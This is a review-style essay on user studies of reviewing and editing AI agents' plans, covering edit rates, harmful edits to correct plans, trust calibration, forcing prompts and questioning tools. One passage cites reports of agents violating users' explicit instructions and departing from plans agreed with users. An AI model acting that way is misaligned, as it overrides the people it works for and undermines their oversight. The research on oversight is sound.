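Participants sent the planner 178 messages. In 169 of these (95%), they had already chosen a fix and told the planner to make it, for instance by splitting a step or using the output of another one. In the other nine, they described the problem and left the fix to the planner, mostly while debugging. The instructions in the benchmark of broken plans also specify the fix.

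The high share of instructions also suggests that these users did most of the diagnosis themselves. Someone with less experience might notice that a profit looks too high without knowing which step to change. The study covered 13 specialists from one lab, so it can't show what such a person would write, if anything.

### More editing without better plans

Zeyu He and colleagues expected the full version to produce better plans than the basic one. The results went slightly the other way.

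| Average per question | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Completeness of the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes taken | 8.16 | 8.26 |
| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Rounds of editing and running | 3.62 | 3.40 |

Thirteen people answered four questions on each version, getting 33 right with the extra tools and 37 without them. That difference is too small to show that the tools did harm. But they brought no visible benefit, even though participants performed about 50% more operations with them. The number of edits is evidently a poor measure of how much a plan has improved.

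Participants said editing the graph took less mental effort with the extra tools (3.9 out of 7) than without them (4.4). They found automatic merging and splitting the easiest methods to use. Attempts that used either one also had better results than attempts that relied on comments about a selected part. However, participants chose their own methods, so they may have used those comments for harder repairs.

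Five participants said their favourite method overall was automatic merging and splitting, four said comments on the whole plan, and four said comments on a selected part. Nobody chose editing by hand, which participants considered laborious but predictable, although they kept returning to it for small jobs such as reconnecting an arrow or tightening a description. One participant, who avoided regenerating whole plans, likened it to "rolling a dice". Another wanted the software to highlight the changes after each revision.

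Better tools may not make plan review as effective as hoped. A user can split a step automatically with one click, but still has to read the new steps and check that they connect properly to the others. Zeyu He and colleagues think richer tools shift effort from writing edits to checking them. Their results fit that explanation, though they didn't measure the two kinds of effort separately.

### What raises and lowers the rate

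Study conditions probably account for much of the editing. Gaole He and colleagues trained participants to use the editor, explained what a badly formed plan looks like and invited them to make the necessary changes. Someone who has just been taught to split steps is likely to look for steps to split. An ordinary user of a shopping agent gets no tutorial and no hint that anything is wrong.

Those participants also earned a bonus of £0.05 for every high-quality plan and every correct result, up to £0.60 on top of about £4 for half an hour's work. Three of the six plans were faultless from the start, so participants could earn the most by leaving those unchanged. But people who are given an editor and know they will be paid for the quality of a plan may well suspect that it needs work.

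Being watched may have a similar effect, because it is awkward to press "accept" without reading the plan when someone is observing. A facilitator was on the video call throughout the Cocoa sessions, the AMBIPOM participants worked in person while the researchers recorded their screens and voices, and those testing Magentic-UI talked aloud as they worked.

Novelty can make users edit plans more or less often. Eight of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI made requests they weren't sure it could handle, to find out what it could do, and some edits in any first session are probably similar experiments. But one of the 12 was lenient because of inexperience, and the researchers using Cocoa gave their own steps to the agent out of curiosity.

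The studies also differed in whether participants were working on their own tasks. In the study by Gaole He and colleagues, participants booked a repair for an imaginary broken television through a simulated service. They could check the plan against the written request, but they had no preferences of their own to add and nothing to lose if the engineer came on the wrong day. Cocoa's participants brought questions from their own research and had reasons to care about which papers the agent read. This may be part of why they changed a larger share of their steps, but the studies define a step differently, so it is impossible to be sure.

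Editing takes effort. In Gaole He and colleagues' study, participants who could edit plans reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and frustration than those who couldn't. One found the planning "really challenging" and mostly left the plans alone because they looked fine, but later decided that a couple had clearly needed another look. People who are busy, or who use an agent to avoid thinking about a chore, have even more reason not to edit.

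None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so the size of each effect is a guess. On balance, people at home probably edit plans for routine errands less often than the study participants did, and the difference may be smaller for work they care about.

As models improve, users should find fewer faults to fix in their plans, but models still can't infer every preference from a one-line request. Edits may therefore become rarer, and a larger share may reflect personal preferences, unless agents learn those too by asking about them or remembering them.

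### The missing figures from products

Companies with plan review in their products are in a much better position to measure how often users edit plans, since their users work on their own tasks with nobody watching them. A brief search found no edit rate from any deployed product. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, users can press "Start research" without opening the plan editor. A speaker discussed the feature in a talk published by AI Engineer, which hosts talks for software developers. The speaker compared the plan to a good analyst's outline, which users can engage with "if they want", but the available account does not indicate how many do.

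Programming agents leave more records of their plans. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examines plan files that developers had saved in open-source projects. These plans most often listed the steps to carry out, the files involved and the tests to run. The collection excludes plans that stay on a developer's own computer, and a saved plan doesn't necessarily show which lines the agent wrote and which the developer changed. The study also leaves open whether having a plan file improves the resulting code.

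Even a published edit rate would need careful interpretation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends plan mode for work with several stages, unclear requirements, serious consequences or changes to many files. Users who follow this advice review plans mainly for their hardest tasks, where there is more to correct. The handbook also says a plan should cover eight things before the user approves it, including what the work will leave out, how to test each result and how to undo the changes. A developer who requires all eight might send a plan back several times for missing items without finding a wrong step.

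If a company announced that 5% of its users edit their plans, the plans might be very good, or the other 95% might not be reading them. To find out which, the company would need to know how many accepted plans were wrong and what happened next, such as whether users stopped the agent halfway or had to repeat their request.

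## Which plan errors users catch, miss and introduce

An edit alone doesn't show whether a plan needed changing. To find out, researchers have to know beforehand which plans are faulty and then rate the plans users end up with. Gaole He and colleagues did this in their study of user trust, where three of the six plans contained a fault. Participants repaired few of the faults and damaged some of the correct plans. How well these results apply to plan review in general depends on which errors the plans contained, because some errors are much easier to see than others.

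### What a user needs to know to see an error

For plan review, it is more useful to sort plan errors by what the user must know to see them than by what is wrong with the plan. Researchers usually take the second approach. For example, the categories in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well language models plan, include misunderstanding the goal, leaving out part of the task, breaking a constraint and putting steps in an order that can't work.

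| Error | Example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The user asked for delivery by Friday, but no step checks the delivery date | The original request |
| Wrong detail | The plan names the wrong Surface model | The request or the user's own records |
| Two actions packed into one step | One step orders a charger and a cable, but the agent performs only one action per step | Knowledge of how the agent turns steps into actions |
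| Clash with an unstated preference | The plan goes to Amazon, but the user has store credit at Microsoft | The user's own wishes and circumstances |
| Step that will fail for a hidden reason | The shop has run out of chargers | Facts about the shop or the agent's tools |

A user can find a missing requirement or a wrong detail by checking the plan against the request line by line. This is dull work, but it takes no special knowledge, and a second language model could do much of it. Only the user can spot a clash with an unstated preference. Careful reading does little to reveal steps that combine several actions or failures that don't show in the plan's wording. For example, a user who reads "Order the charger and a cable" can't tell from that step that the cable will never arrive.

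It isn't clear how common each kind of plan error is in everyday use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' reports of agents going wrong, including posts from a Reddit forum about Claude. Only 117 of the reports (1.8%) concerned an unexpected plan. In one, the agent kept proposing to build a new email service when one already existed. Many more described an agent violating an explicit instruction (13.0%) or departing from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user (11.5%). But people can report only what they notice, and someone who approves a plan with a missing requirement will probably report what was wrong with the result without mentioning the plan.

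### Three faulty plans and three correct ones

Gaole He and colleagues assigned 248 participants to four groups, which differed in whether participants could edit the plan and whether they supervised its execution.

| Participants per group | Agent executes alone | User supervises execution |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed | 63 | 64 |
| Plan editable | 61 | 60 |

In the supervised groups, the agent proposed an action for each main step. The participant could let it go ahead, send feedback, or choose a different action and fill in the details by hand. Participants could not change the plan once execution had begun. Everything ran in a simulation on GPT-3.5-turbo, so no real payments or engineer visits took place.

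The researchers picked the six tasks after a small pilot in which people rated how risky it would be to rely on the assistant. The three riskier tasks (currency trades, a credit card repayment and a television repair) had faulty plans, while the three less risky ones (alarms, flights and a trip to Japan) had correct plans. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of a faulty plan from that of a riskier task.

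They rated each plan on a five-point scale:

1. The plan leaves out part of the request.
2. It covers the request, but a main step contains two actions.
3. At least one step doesn't match the action that the task needs.
4. The actions are right, but a detail is missing or wrong.
5. The plan is complete and correct.

The currency plan started at 2 because its second step contained both trades. The agent, limited to one action per step, bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step would have fixed the plan.

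The credit card plan started at 3. The user had supplied only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step to look up the full number. The user had to add that step to repair the plan.

The television plan, also rated 3, ended with the unnecessary step of notifying the user. In the sample run that Gaole He and colleagues published, the agent requested the same repair twice, presumably because it had to do something for that step.

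All three faulty plans covered the whole request, so participants couldn't find the faults by comparing the plan with the request. They had to think about what the agent could do and what each action required. The tutorial and the list of available actions gave some help to those who could edit. The study tested two of the hardest kinds of error in the table above and none of the easy ones. It also didn't test unstated preferences, because the tasks were invented and participants had no preferences about them.

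### One fault that some people repaired

The next table shows the average plan rating and the share of tasks that ended correctly. Where a cell has two ratings, the first is for the group whose agent executed alone and the second is for the group that supervised its agent. Arrows go from the value for the fixed plan to the value for the editable one.

| Task | Rating, plan fixed | Rating, plan editable | Success, agent alone | Success, supervised |
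|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% → 10% | 0% → 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% → 66% | 72% → 75% |
| Television | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% → 36% | 42% → 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% → 75% | 89% → 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% → 92% | 91% → 90% |
| Trip | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% → 3% | 23% → 22% |

The currency task is the study's best evidence for letting people edit plans. None of the 127 participants with a fixed plan completed both trades, compared with about 14 of the 121 with an editable plan. Supervising the execution didn't help the fixed-plan group, because the second trade had no step of its own and they couldn't add one. The plan ratings are consistent with about 14 repairs. A full repair raises this plan's rating from 2 to 5, so 14 would lift the average by about 0.35, which is close to the actual rise.

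The other 107 or so did not succeed, although the tutorial had covered this fault. Participants used the split button 126 times across the six plans, so most of those splits were either made in other plans or failed to fix this one.

The credit card plan didn't improve, and the television plan became significantly worse. The second result is surprising because deleting the last step would have fixed the plan, and deletion was the most common edit. Either few participants deleted the right step, or the harm from their other edits outweighed the benefit of deleting it.

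### Damage to correct plans

Editing lowered the ratings of all three correct plans, and each drop was statistically significant. Some drop was almost inevitable, since a plan that starts at the maximum rating of 5 can't improve and a single careless edit lowers the average. The size of the drop is more informative. When the agent executed alone, the alarm plan lost 0.7 points on average. A plan can lose at most four points, so at least one participant in six must have made it worse.

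Alarm tasks succeeded significantly less often when users could edit the plan than when it was fixed. Bad edits seem to explain the difference. When Gaole He and colleagues excluded the plans that editing had made worse, the success rate for alarm tasks rose from 75% to 94% with the agent working alone and from 82% to 88% with supervision, about the same as for fixed plans.

The researchers don't report which edits made plans worse, but the alarm plan shows how users could introduce errors. The request was for an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except that Thursday's should move to eight in the evening. The plan set all five alarms, cancelled Thursday's and then created the new one. A participant might have deleted the cancellation as unnecessary, which would leave two alarms on Thursday. Another might have assumed that "evening" was a slip and changed it to eight in the morning. Either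 edit would seem sensible to a user who had misread the plan or the request, and the agent has no way to detect the mistake.

The two groups with editable plans had the same alarm plan and the same editor, but one group's ratings fell to 4.3 and the other's only to 4.8. The group with the smaller drop supervised execution, and may have learned from earlier tasks how steps become actions and so edited more carefully. The difference could also be chance, since a handful of ruined plans can move an average taken over about 60.

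### Trust that barely followed quality

To score calibrated trust, Gaole He and colleagues compared participants' trust that a plan would give a correct outcome with the plan's rating:

CTₚ = 𝟙(trust = yes and rating = 5) + 𝟙(trust = no and rating < 5)

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A user who trusts the currency plan scores 1 if they first split the step properly and 0 if they left the plan unedited.

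The average was 0.51 in one group and 0.50 in the other three. Three of the six plans were correct, so a person who answered "yes" to every plan without reading or editing any of them would score exactly 0.50.

When people could not edit the faulty plans, between 79% and 97% trusted them, depending on the task and the group. Across all participants and tasks, the correlation between a plan's rating and whether people trusted it was only 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who knew more about language models trusted the assistant more but were no better at telling good plans from bad.

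The option to edit didn't improve calibration on any task. On the alarm task it made calibration significantly worse, probably because some participants damaged the plan and kept trusting it. The results don't support the researchers' expectation that editing would make people think critically, as debugging does. The researchers suspect the plans seemed too plausible because they were neatly numbered and covered everything in the request. One participant couldn't find "any space for improvement".

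The score is too harsh in one respect, because participants were asked about the outcome but scored against the rating of the plan, and the two didn't always agree. In the groups with a fixed credit card plan, 79% and 89% of participants trusted it, and the task succeeded 78% and 72% of the time. "Yes" was more likely to be right about the outcome, but it scored 0. Trusting the trip plan, by contrast, counted as correct even though the task usually failed for reasons that arose during execution.

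The currency plan is a fairer test of judgment because it always failed when people couldn't edit it, yet 80% to 89% of them trusted it. At least 90% trusted the television repair plan, which succeeded less than half the time. So participants trusted some plans far too much, but the average of 0.50 makes their judgment look worse than it was.

### More effort and less confidence

In this study, editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, mostly without producing better plans. Supervising execution affected different workload ratings, namely effort and how well participants thought they had done.

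People who could edit plans were also significantly less confident in them than people who could neither edit nor supervise. Some doubt was justified, since half the plans were faulty, but it didn't help participants pick out the faulty ones, so it looks more like general unease than insight. They may have felt responsible for the plans because they could change them. The groups did not differ significantly on a separate questionnaire about trust in the assistant as a whole, and more than 80% of participants' written comments were positive.

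### When editing is worth it

If editing helps with faulty plans and harms correct ones, whether to offer it depends on how many plans are faulty. Let *f* be the share of faulty plans, *G* the gain in success when people can edit a faulty plan, and *L* the loss when they can edit a correct one. Editing raises the overall success rate when

*f* × *G* > (1 − *f*) × *L*, or equivalently *f* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

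Averaging the success rates in Gaole He and colleagues' study over the three faulty plans and the three correct ones gives these values:

| Execution | Plans | Plan fixed | Plan editable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Faulty | 0.380 | 0.467 | +0.087 |
| Supervised | Correct | 0.677 | 0.647 | −0.030 |
| Agent alone | Faulty | 0.407 | 0.373 | −0.033 |
| Agent alone | Correct | 0.663 | 0.567 | −0.097 |

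With supervised execution, *G* is 0.087 and *L* is 0.030, so editing breaks even when 0.030 / 0.117, or about 26%, of plans are faulty. Suppose an agent writes 100 plans and 40 are faulty. Editing would rescue about 3.5 tasks and spoil 1.8, a small net gain. If ten are faulty, it would rescue 0.9 and spoil 2.7. When the agent executed alone, participants with editable plans did worse on both faulty and sound plans, so no share of faulty plans would make editing worthwhile.

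These figures are only an illustration. Only the gain on the currency task and the loss on the alarms were statistically significant; most of the differences in success behind the figures were not. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 0.08 either side of the gain and 0.07 either side of the loss, so the break-even point could be almost anywhere. It also depends heavily on single tasks, rising to 32% without the currency task and dropping to 10% without the alarms.

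The formula also weights all failures equally, but a missed debt repayment does more harm than a missed alarm. If failures on tasks with faulty plans were five times as harmful as other failures, editing would be worthwhile once about 6% of plans were faulty. The formula leaves out the time users spend on review, and including it would raise that threshold.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) examines a similar trade-off with a language model as the reviewer. GPT-4 wrote 100 plans for a block-stacking puzzle, 45 of them invalid, and then checked them all. It accepted 38 of the invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. The 100 checks therefore prevented seven failures and discarded one good plan. The model missed most of the errors, much like the people in the currency task, but did little damage because it could only accept or reject plans. Letting people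 send a plan back but not rewrite it might limit the harm in the same way.

Editing breaks even when 26% of plans are faulty, a rate newer models may rarely reach. In the test by Zeyu He and colleagues, only 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's plans were faulty. At that rate, the formula predicts that editing would result in nearly three fewer successes per 100 tasks. This assumes people would damage a newer agent's plans just as often. The formula also counts a plan as correct if it satisfies the written request, so an edit that sends the agent to the user's preferred shop would not count as an improvement, even though such edits are many users' reason for reviewing plans.

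### Do the results hold for today's agents?

The most serious reason to doubt this finding is the plan format, which limited each step to one action. Few current agents have that limit. Magentic-UI can make a dozen clicks in one step, so two trades in one step would probably cause no trouble. But this objection also weakens the case for editing, because steps with more than one action were the only fault that participants fixed often enough to make a measurable difference.

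GPT-3.5-turbo was also weak at executing plans. A current model would probably look up the full card number without being told to, and notify the user without submitting a second repair request. It might also compensate for bad edits, for example by checking with the user about the two alarms on Thursday. Both the gain and the loss from editing should therefore shrink, but this study doesn't show which would shrink more.

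The participants were also crowd workers with imaginary errands, so they may have had little reason to read closely, and the bonus they earned for good plans was small. Real stakes would probably make people warier, since participants who saw more risk in a task trusted its plan less (a correlation of −0.29). But a user who distrusts a plan still has to find the fault, and may make the plan worse while looking for it.

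The study of AMBIPOM gives some idea of what more expert and better-informed users can do. Its participants knew their plans might be faulty and could test them by running them. Their final plans had nearly all the essential steps, but about a third of the answers were still wrong, so most of the remaining errors were probably in the details or in the agents' execution. Zeyu He and colleagues assigned error types at random but reported only overall results, so the study doesn't show which types people caught.

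No one appears to have directly replicated Gaole He and colleagues' experiment with a stronger model. The closest test of whether people spot planted errors is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people were given five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a tidier version of a city council's minutes. GPT-4o had prepared a plan and a finished draft for each task. Two plans were sound, one contained a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one had irrelevant steps. Each draft based on a faulty plan had the same fault.

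These errors are closer to those a user can find by comparing a plan with the request. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues couldn't edit anything, but they wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the fault. Some participants first answered questions designed to make them think about the plan. Across all the groups, people judged the faulty work less accurately than the sound work, even though they could notice each fault in both the plan and the draft.

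That finding is uncertain because a second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, found more accurate answers on the faulty tasks. The paper doesn't explain the conflict. Each type of error also appeared in a different task, so people may have done better with one type because its task was easier. Ghosh and colleagues decline to compare the types for this reason.

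The most useful evidence on unstated preferences comes from *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 spreadsheet users did personal tasks, such as drawing up a household budget or choosing a holiday from a large table of destinations. Each person did one task with a planning mode and one without. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo. In planning mode, it asked clarifying questions, then showed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps.

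Kumar and colleagues recorded when participants raised each new requirement. In planning mode, participants volunteered 46% of them and gave another 37% in answer to the agent's questions. They added only 7% after seeing the plan and 10% after seeing changes to the spreadsheet. Participants raised about 6.5 new requirements per task, so the plan prompted roughly one for every two tasks. It might have prompted more if the agent hadn't asked its questions first, since people had already stated many of their preferences by the time they read the plan.

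Without planning mode, 35% of new requirements emerged only after the agent had started changing the spreadsheet. The planning stage therefore got people to say what they wanted earlier, though this seems to be mostly because of the questions. The finished workbooks had similar features with or without planning mode, and participants were about equally satisfied with them. Ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw. The plans contained no planted errors, so the study can't show whether the other 14 missed anything.

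## Aids that help people examine a plan

Giving people a tool for editing plans did not make them better at telling faulty plans from sound ones. An interface might help more if it made users think before accepting a plan or let them ask questions about it. Researchers have run an experiment on each idea and proposed several others that nobody appears to have tested.

### Prompts that interrupt quick acceptance

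A cognitive forcing function is an interruption, such as a prompt, that makes a person think a decision through instead of quickly accepting a plausible answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to advice from AI systems. In that study, such interruptions reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong AI output, more than simple explanations of the advice did. However, people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

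Ghosh and colleagues tested such prompts in their experiment with planted faults, in which 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. They recruited participants online in the UK and the US in summer 2025 and divided them into four groups.

| Group | People | What they did before giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Pressed a "Proceed" button |
| Assumptions | 45 | Opened at least one step, read "What assumptions underlie plan step…", and ticked suggested answers or wrote their own |
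| What-if | 50 | Answered "Which is the most critical step in the plan?" and then "What happens if this step fails or changes?" |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt |

The researchers designed the assumptions prompt to make people analyse an argument and the what-if prompt to make them test a hypothesis, two skills from Diane Halpern's account of critical thinking. With the charger plan, a user who is asked about assumptions might notice that "find charger on Amazon" depends on Amazon selling the official one. A user who is asked what happens if the step fails might think of the charger being out of stock and add a second shop, which would be useful, but the agent would still start in the wrong place.

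Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use, from 1 to 5. They then answered their group's prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback, which could earn them a bonus if it was good. The researchers counted accepting faulty work as overreliance and rejecting sound work as underreliance.

### Weak evidence for the assumptions prompt

People accepted faulty work least often in the assumptions group and most often in the what-if group. The gap was about 15 to 20 percentage points, by a rough calculation from the published statistics. This was the only significant difference in overreliance between groups. Neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt, so the assumptions prompt may have done little while the what-if prompt increased overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively.

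A prompt that makes people suspicious could also lead them to reject good plans. This matters because participants who could edit plans often damaged correct ones. There was no sign of this effect here, as underreliance was highest in the group with no prompt, though the difference was not significant.

The readiness rating was the closest measure of trust. People in the assumptions group changed their rating more often than people with no prompt, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for individual differences and for each person having judged several tasks. The comparison also counted increases and decreases alike, so it shows only that people reconsidered.

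The same kind of adjustment exactly reversed the order of the groups on accuracy, the share of tasks on which people correctly identified the fault or correctly found none. In the unadjusted data, the assumptions group was the most accurate, followed by the groups with both prompts, no prompt and the what-if prompt. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. The researchers may have accidentally coded wrong judgments as 1 and right ones as 0 in the adjusted analysis. The last column shows what the adjusted figures would be in that case.

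| Group | Adjusted accuracy as published | If the coding was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

Reversed coding would restore the original order and explain why the two analyses disagree about whether people judged faulty or sound work better. It is also consistent with the appendix, which treats the low figure for the assumptions group as a good result. However, it would mean that people who enjoy thinking were slightly less accurate, which is unexpected, although that result was not significant under either coding.

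Even if this explanation is right, it is still unclear whether the assumptions group differed from the group with no prompt. One test in the appendix shows a clear difference (p = 0.002), and another does not (p = 0.33). The researchers would need to recheck the data to resolve this.

### Hints in the suggested answers

The assumptions prompt may have worked partly because some of its suggested answers pointed to the plan's errors. In the task on product reviews, the faulty step was to emphasise what users liked, although many of the reviews were negative. One suggested answer for that step mentioned presenting "a balanced view of positives and negatives". In the council task, the plan left out the requested follow-up actions. A suggested answer for its last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness."

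Anyone who opened those steps therefore got a strong hint. The what-if prompt used the same wording for every task and contained no hints. This difference could explain some of the gap between the groups.

The assumptions prompt could still be useful, because GPT-4o helped write the suggested answers and a commercial product could generate them the same way. It's unclear how often a model would find a fault that nobody had planted. If a model can write an answer that points to the fault, it might be simpler to have the model report the fault to the user.

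### How people felt about the prompts

Participants' impressions didn't closely match the results. Those who answered both prompts rated them significantly more helpful than those who answered only one did, but they weren't significantly more accurate than any other group. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they thought the questions encouraged critical thinking, even though one group had answered no special questions.

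In participants' own descriptions of their thinking, the assumptions group most often showed signs of testing hypotheses, while the what-if group most often analysed arguments. The researchers had intended the reverse, although the difference was not significant. People asked to imagine a step failing seem to have checked whether the step made sense instead of working out the consequences.

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people, who talked through their work on three of the tasks. Before any prompt appeared, only four of them read the plan first, although the software displayed it before the draft. Five concentrated on the draft, and three consulted the plan when needed. To answer the prompts, the participants had to look at steps they had skipped, and many also went back to the source documents.

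One interviewee had skimmed the report on the product reviews and did not know how to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led them back to a step that seemed to rely on information the task hadn't supplied. Others found the prompts a nuisance. One called the assumptions prompt "more annoying than helpful", and another said the what-if prompt interrupted their train of thought.

Six of the 12 interviewees liked the assumptions prompt best, four preferred the what-if prompt and one preferred no prompt. Five would keep the assumptions prompt for everyday work, three would keep what-if, two wanted both and two wanted neither. Interviewees repeated the same two tasks with each prompt, so by the second round they already knew the plans. Their preferences are informative, but the interviews can't show which prompt helps people find more faults.

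### Whether the prompts would work before execution

Everyone in the experiment saw the finished draft before answering a prompt, but a user who reviews a plan before execution has only the plan, which probably makes faults harder to find. For example, the step "Emphasise commonly cited positives" may look reasonable until the agent writes a very positive report on an app that keeps losing people's reminders.

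The prompts may also help less when users have no draft to distract them from the plan. In the interviews, they were useful partly because they sent people back from the draft to the plan. Users without a draft can still press "accept" without reading anything, though.

Catching a fault would be more useful, however, because the agent would not yet have spent time on the task or placed an order. The experiment therefore gives a reason to try an assumptions prompt before the agent acts, but not a reliable estimate of how many faults people would catch. It also tested only writing tasks, in which users can judge a step by common sense. Asking about assumptions would help little with the currency plan if the user did not know that each step was limited to one action.

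### Letting people question the plan

A user could ask questions about a plan instead of answering them. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues studied this with a family's schedule in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026). Participants were given 19 activities, such as Alice's basketball training, Bob's piano lesson and the parent's drink with friends, and chose which to fit into one day. Each activity was worth one to three points, and only the parent could drive.

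Many of the activities conflicted. The researchers define a conflict as a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan can achieve every smaller part of the set. A correction is a set of goals that makes the rest achievable if the user gives it up, with no goal given up unnecessarily. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. Then:

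- the only conflict is {dinner, match}
- the corrections are {dinner} and {match}

If the match is worth three points, dinner two and shopping one, the parent should give up dinner and keep four points. Every correction has to include at least one goal from every conflict. This is easy with one conflict and very hard with the 224 in the main task. Choosing the most valuable activities first did not work either. The best schedule scored 27 points and left out the drink with friends, which was worth three.

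A conventional planning program worked out the conflicts and corrections. The 131 participants, recruited online, differed in how they could ask about them:

- **Fixed questions (65 people):** they picked from a short list, such as why a goal was not satisfied, whether it could be, what would happen if they insisted on it, and how to achieve it. The answers followed simple templates.
- **Chat (66 people):** they typed questions in their own words or clicked on suggested ones. They could ask about several goals at once and follow up on an answer. GPT-4.1-mini translated their questions for the planning program and put its answers into ordinary language.

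The software did not have the point value of each activity. It could identify what a choice would rule out, but the participants had to decide what to give up.

| Result | Chat | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average minutes used, out of 15 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The scores did not differ significantly. Chat users asked half as many questions, partly because one question, such as whether any other goal would fit, could check all the remaining activities at once. They rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but as with the forcing prompts, how helped people felt did not reliably reflect how well they did.

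Chat users who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but users with fixed questions showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation suits people who engage with it. It might equally be that more motivated people asked more questions and tried harder, although that doesn't explain why the pattern appeared in only one group.

In the study's pilot, people without planning experience struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggested questions to the chat. These made up 62% of the questions that chat users asked in the main study. A chat box without suggested questions would probably get little use.

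Fouilhé and colleagues didn't include a group without explanations because an earlier study had already found explanations of goal conflicts more effective than none. They also excluded people who never used the explanations, so the results don't show how many users would ask for them.

The larger limitation for plan review is that participants never saw the plans themselves. They chose goals and learned which ones were compatible, but had no steps to check for faults. The study is therefore evidence about deciding what a plan should achieve, as when a user asks whether the charger can come from Microsoft's shop and still arrive by Friday.

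The answers were also more dependable than those most agents could give, because a planning program had calculated every conflict in advance and the language model only had to interpret the question and report the result. It interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. An agent that explains its own shopping plan has no such program and may give a convincing but wrong answer. Questioning the plan could then make the user trust it more without good reason.

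### Three untested proposals

Gaole He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan. They reason that users can't easily tell how a written step will turn into an action, or how an edit will change that action. In the currency plan, a user would have seen two trades in the second step but only one action next to it. After splitting the step, the user would have seen two actions and known the repair had worked.

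This would suit an agent that performs one action per step. A browser agent may need many actions per step, and some depend on pages it hasn't opened yet. A full list would be long and partly guesswork, and a wrong prediction might falsely reassure people. It may be better to predict only the actions that matter most, such as payments and messages to other people. The step labels in *AgentClick* are a simpler version of the same idea.

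They also propose simulating the plan before the user reviews it. The agent would do a trial run, and the user would see the results alongside the plan before deciding whether to change anything. The idea came from a participant who wanted to plan, test, observe and then return to planning. Unlike confirmation at intervals during the real run, a trial would show the user the outcome before the agent took any real action.

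A trial run could reveal problems that no one can find by reading the plan. In the same study, 235 of the 717 tasks with top-rated plans still ended wrongly, although a user reviewing only the plan would have been right to approve it. In nearly all of these, the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

However, a faithful simulation needs a safe copy of the bank, shop or airline, which the researchers had because their whole study was simulated. A real shopping agent could rehearse the search and stop before placing the order, but it could not rehearse a repair booking without contacting the repair company. Simulating a task that takes hours might also use up the time that plan review is supposed to save.

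Users might not notice a fault in the results either. Participants in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues saw each plan together with its outcome, and many still missed the faults. A trial run could also lead users to judge the result and ignore the plan, which is a problem when the plan is faulty but the result looks good.

Gaole He and colleagues also propose letting users expand a plan's details when they want them. Some participants found the plans too detailed, but people need details to find certain flaws. Showing only the main steps would shorten the average plan in their study from about 15 lines to three.

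A user would then have to know which steps to open. Someone who sees only "Order the charger" can't tell that the line beneath it names the wrong laptop model. Opening steps also takes effort. In an early study for *Plover* with six users, one found it mentally taxing to open each step separately. Another found reviewing every step demanding and wanted a preview of the expected outcome instead, which supports using the trial run. A display could reduce the problem by automatically opening the riskiest steps, if the software can identify them.

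### When the extra effort pays off

All these aids require effort, which people may be using an agent to avoid. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload between their four groups, which is encouraging. On average, people given the assumptions prompt examined more steps than they had to. But they were paid for an hour's work and answered a prompt only five times. Someone who sees the same question before every task may soon start ticking the first answer without reading it.

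The time cost is easy to estimate roughly. Let *f* be the share of plans that are faulty, *c* the additional share of faulty plans that people catch because of a prompt, *h* the minutes saved by each catch, and *t* the minutes the prompt takes. The prompt saves time overall when

*f* × *c* × *h* > *t*.

Suppose a prompt takes half a minute and helps people catch an extra 10% of faulty plans. If half of all plans are faulty, as in Gaole He and colleagues' study, each extra catch has to save more than 10 minutes on average for the prompt to save time overall. If only 2.5% are faulty, the rate for GPT-5-mini's plans in the test by Zeyu He and colleagues, each has to save more than 200 minutes. This calculation leaves out harm that can't be measured in minutes, such as a payment to the wrong account. Still, as agents improve, it increasingly makes sense to reserve prompts for payments, long runs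 and actions that are hard to undo, instead of interrupting users over every plan.

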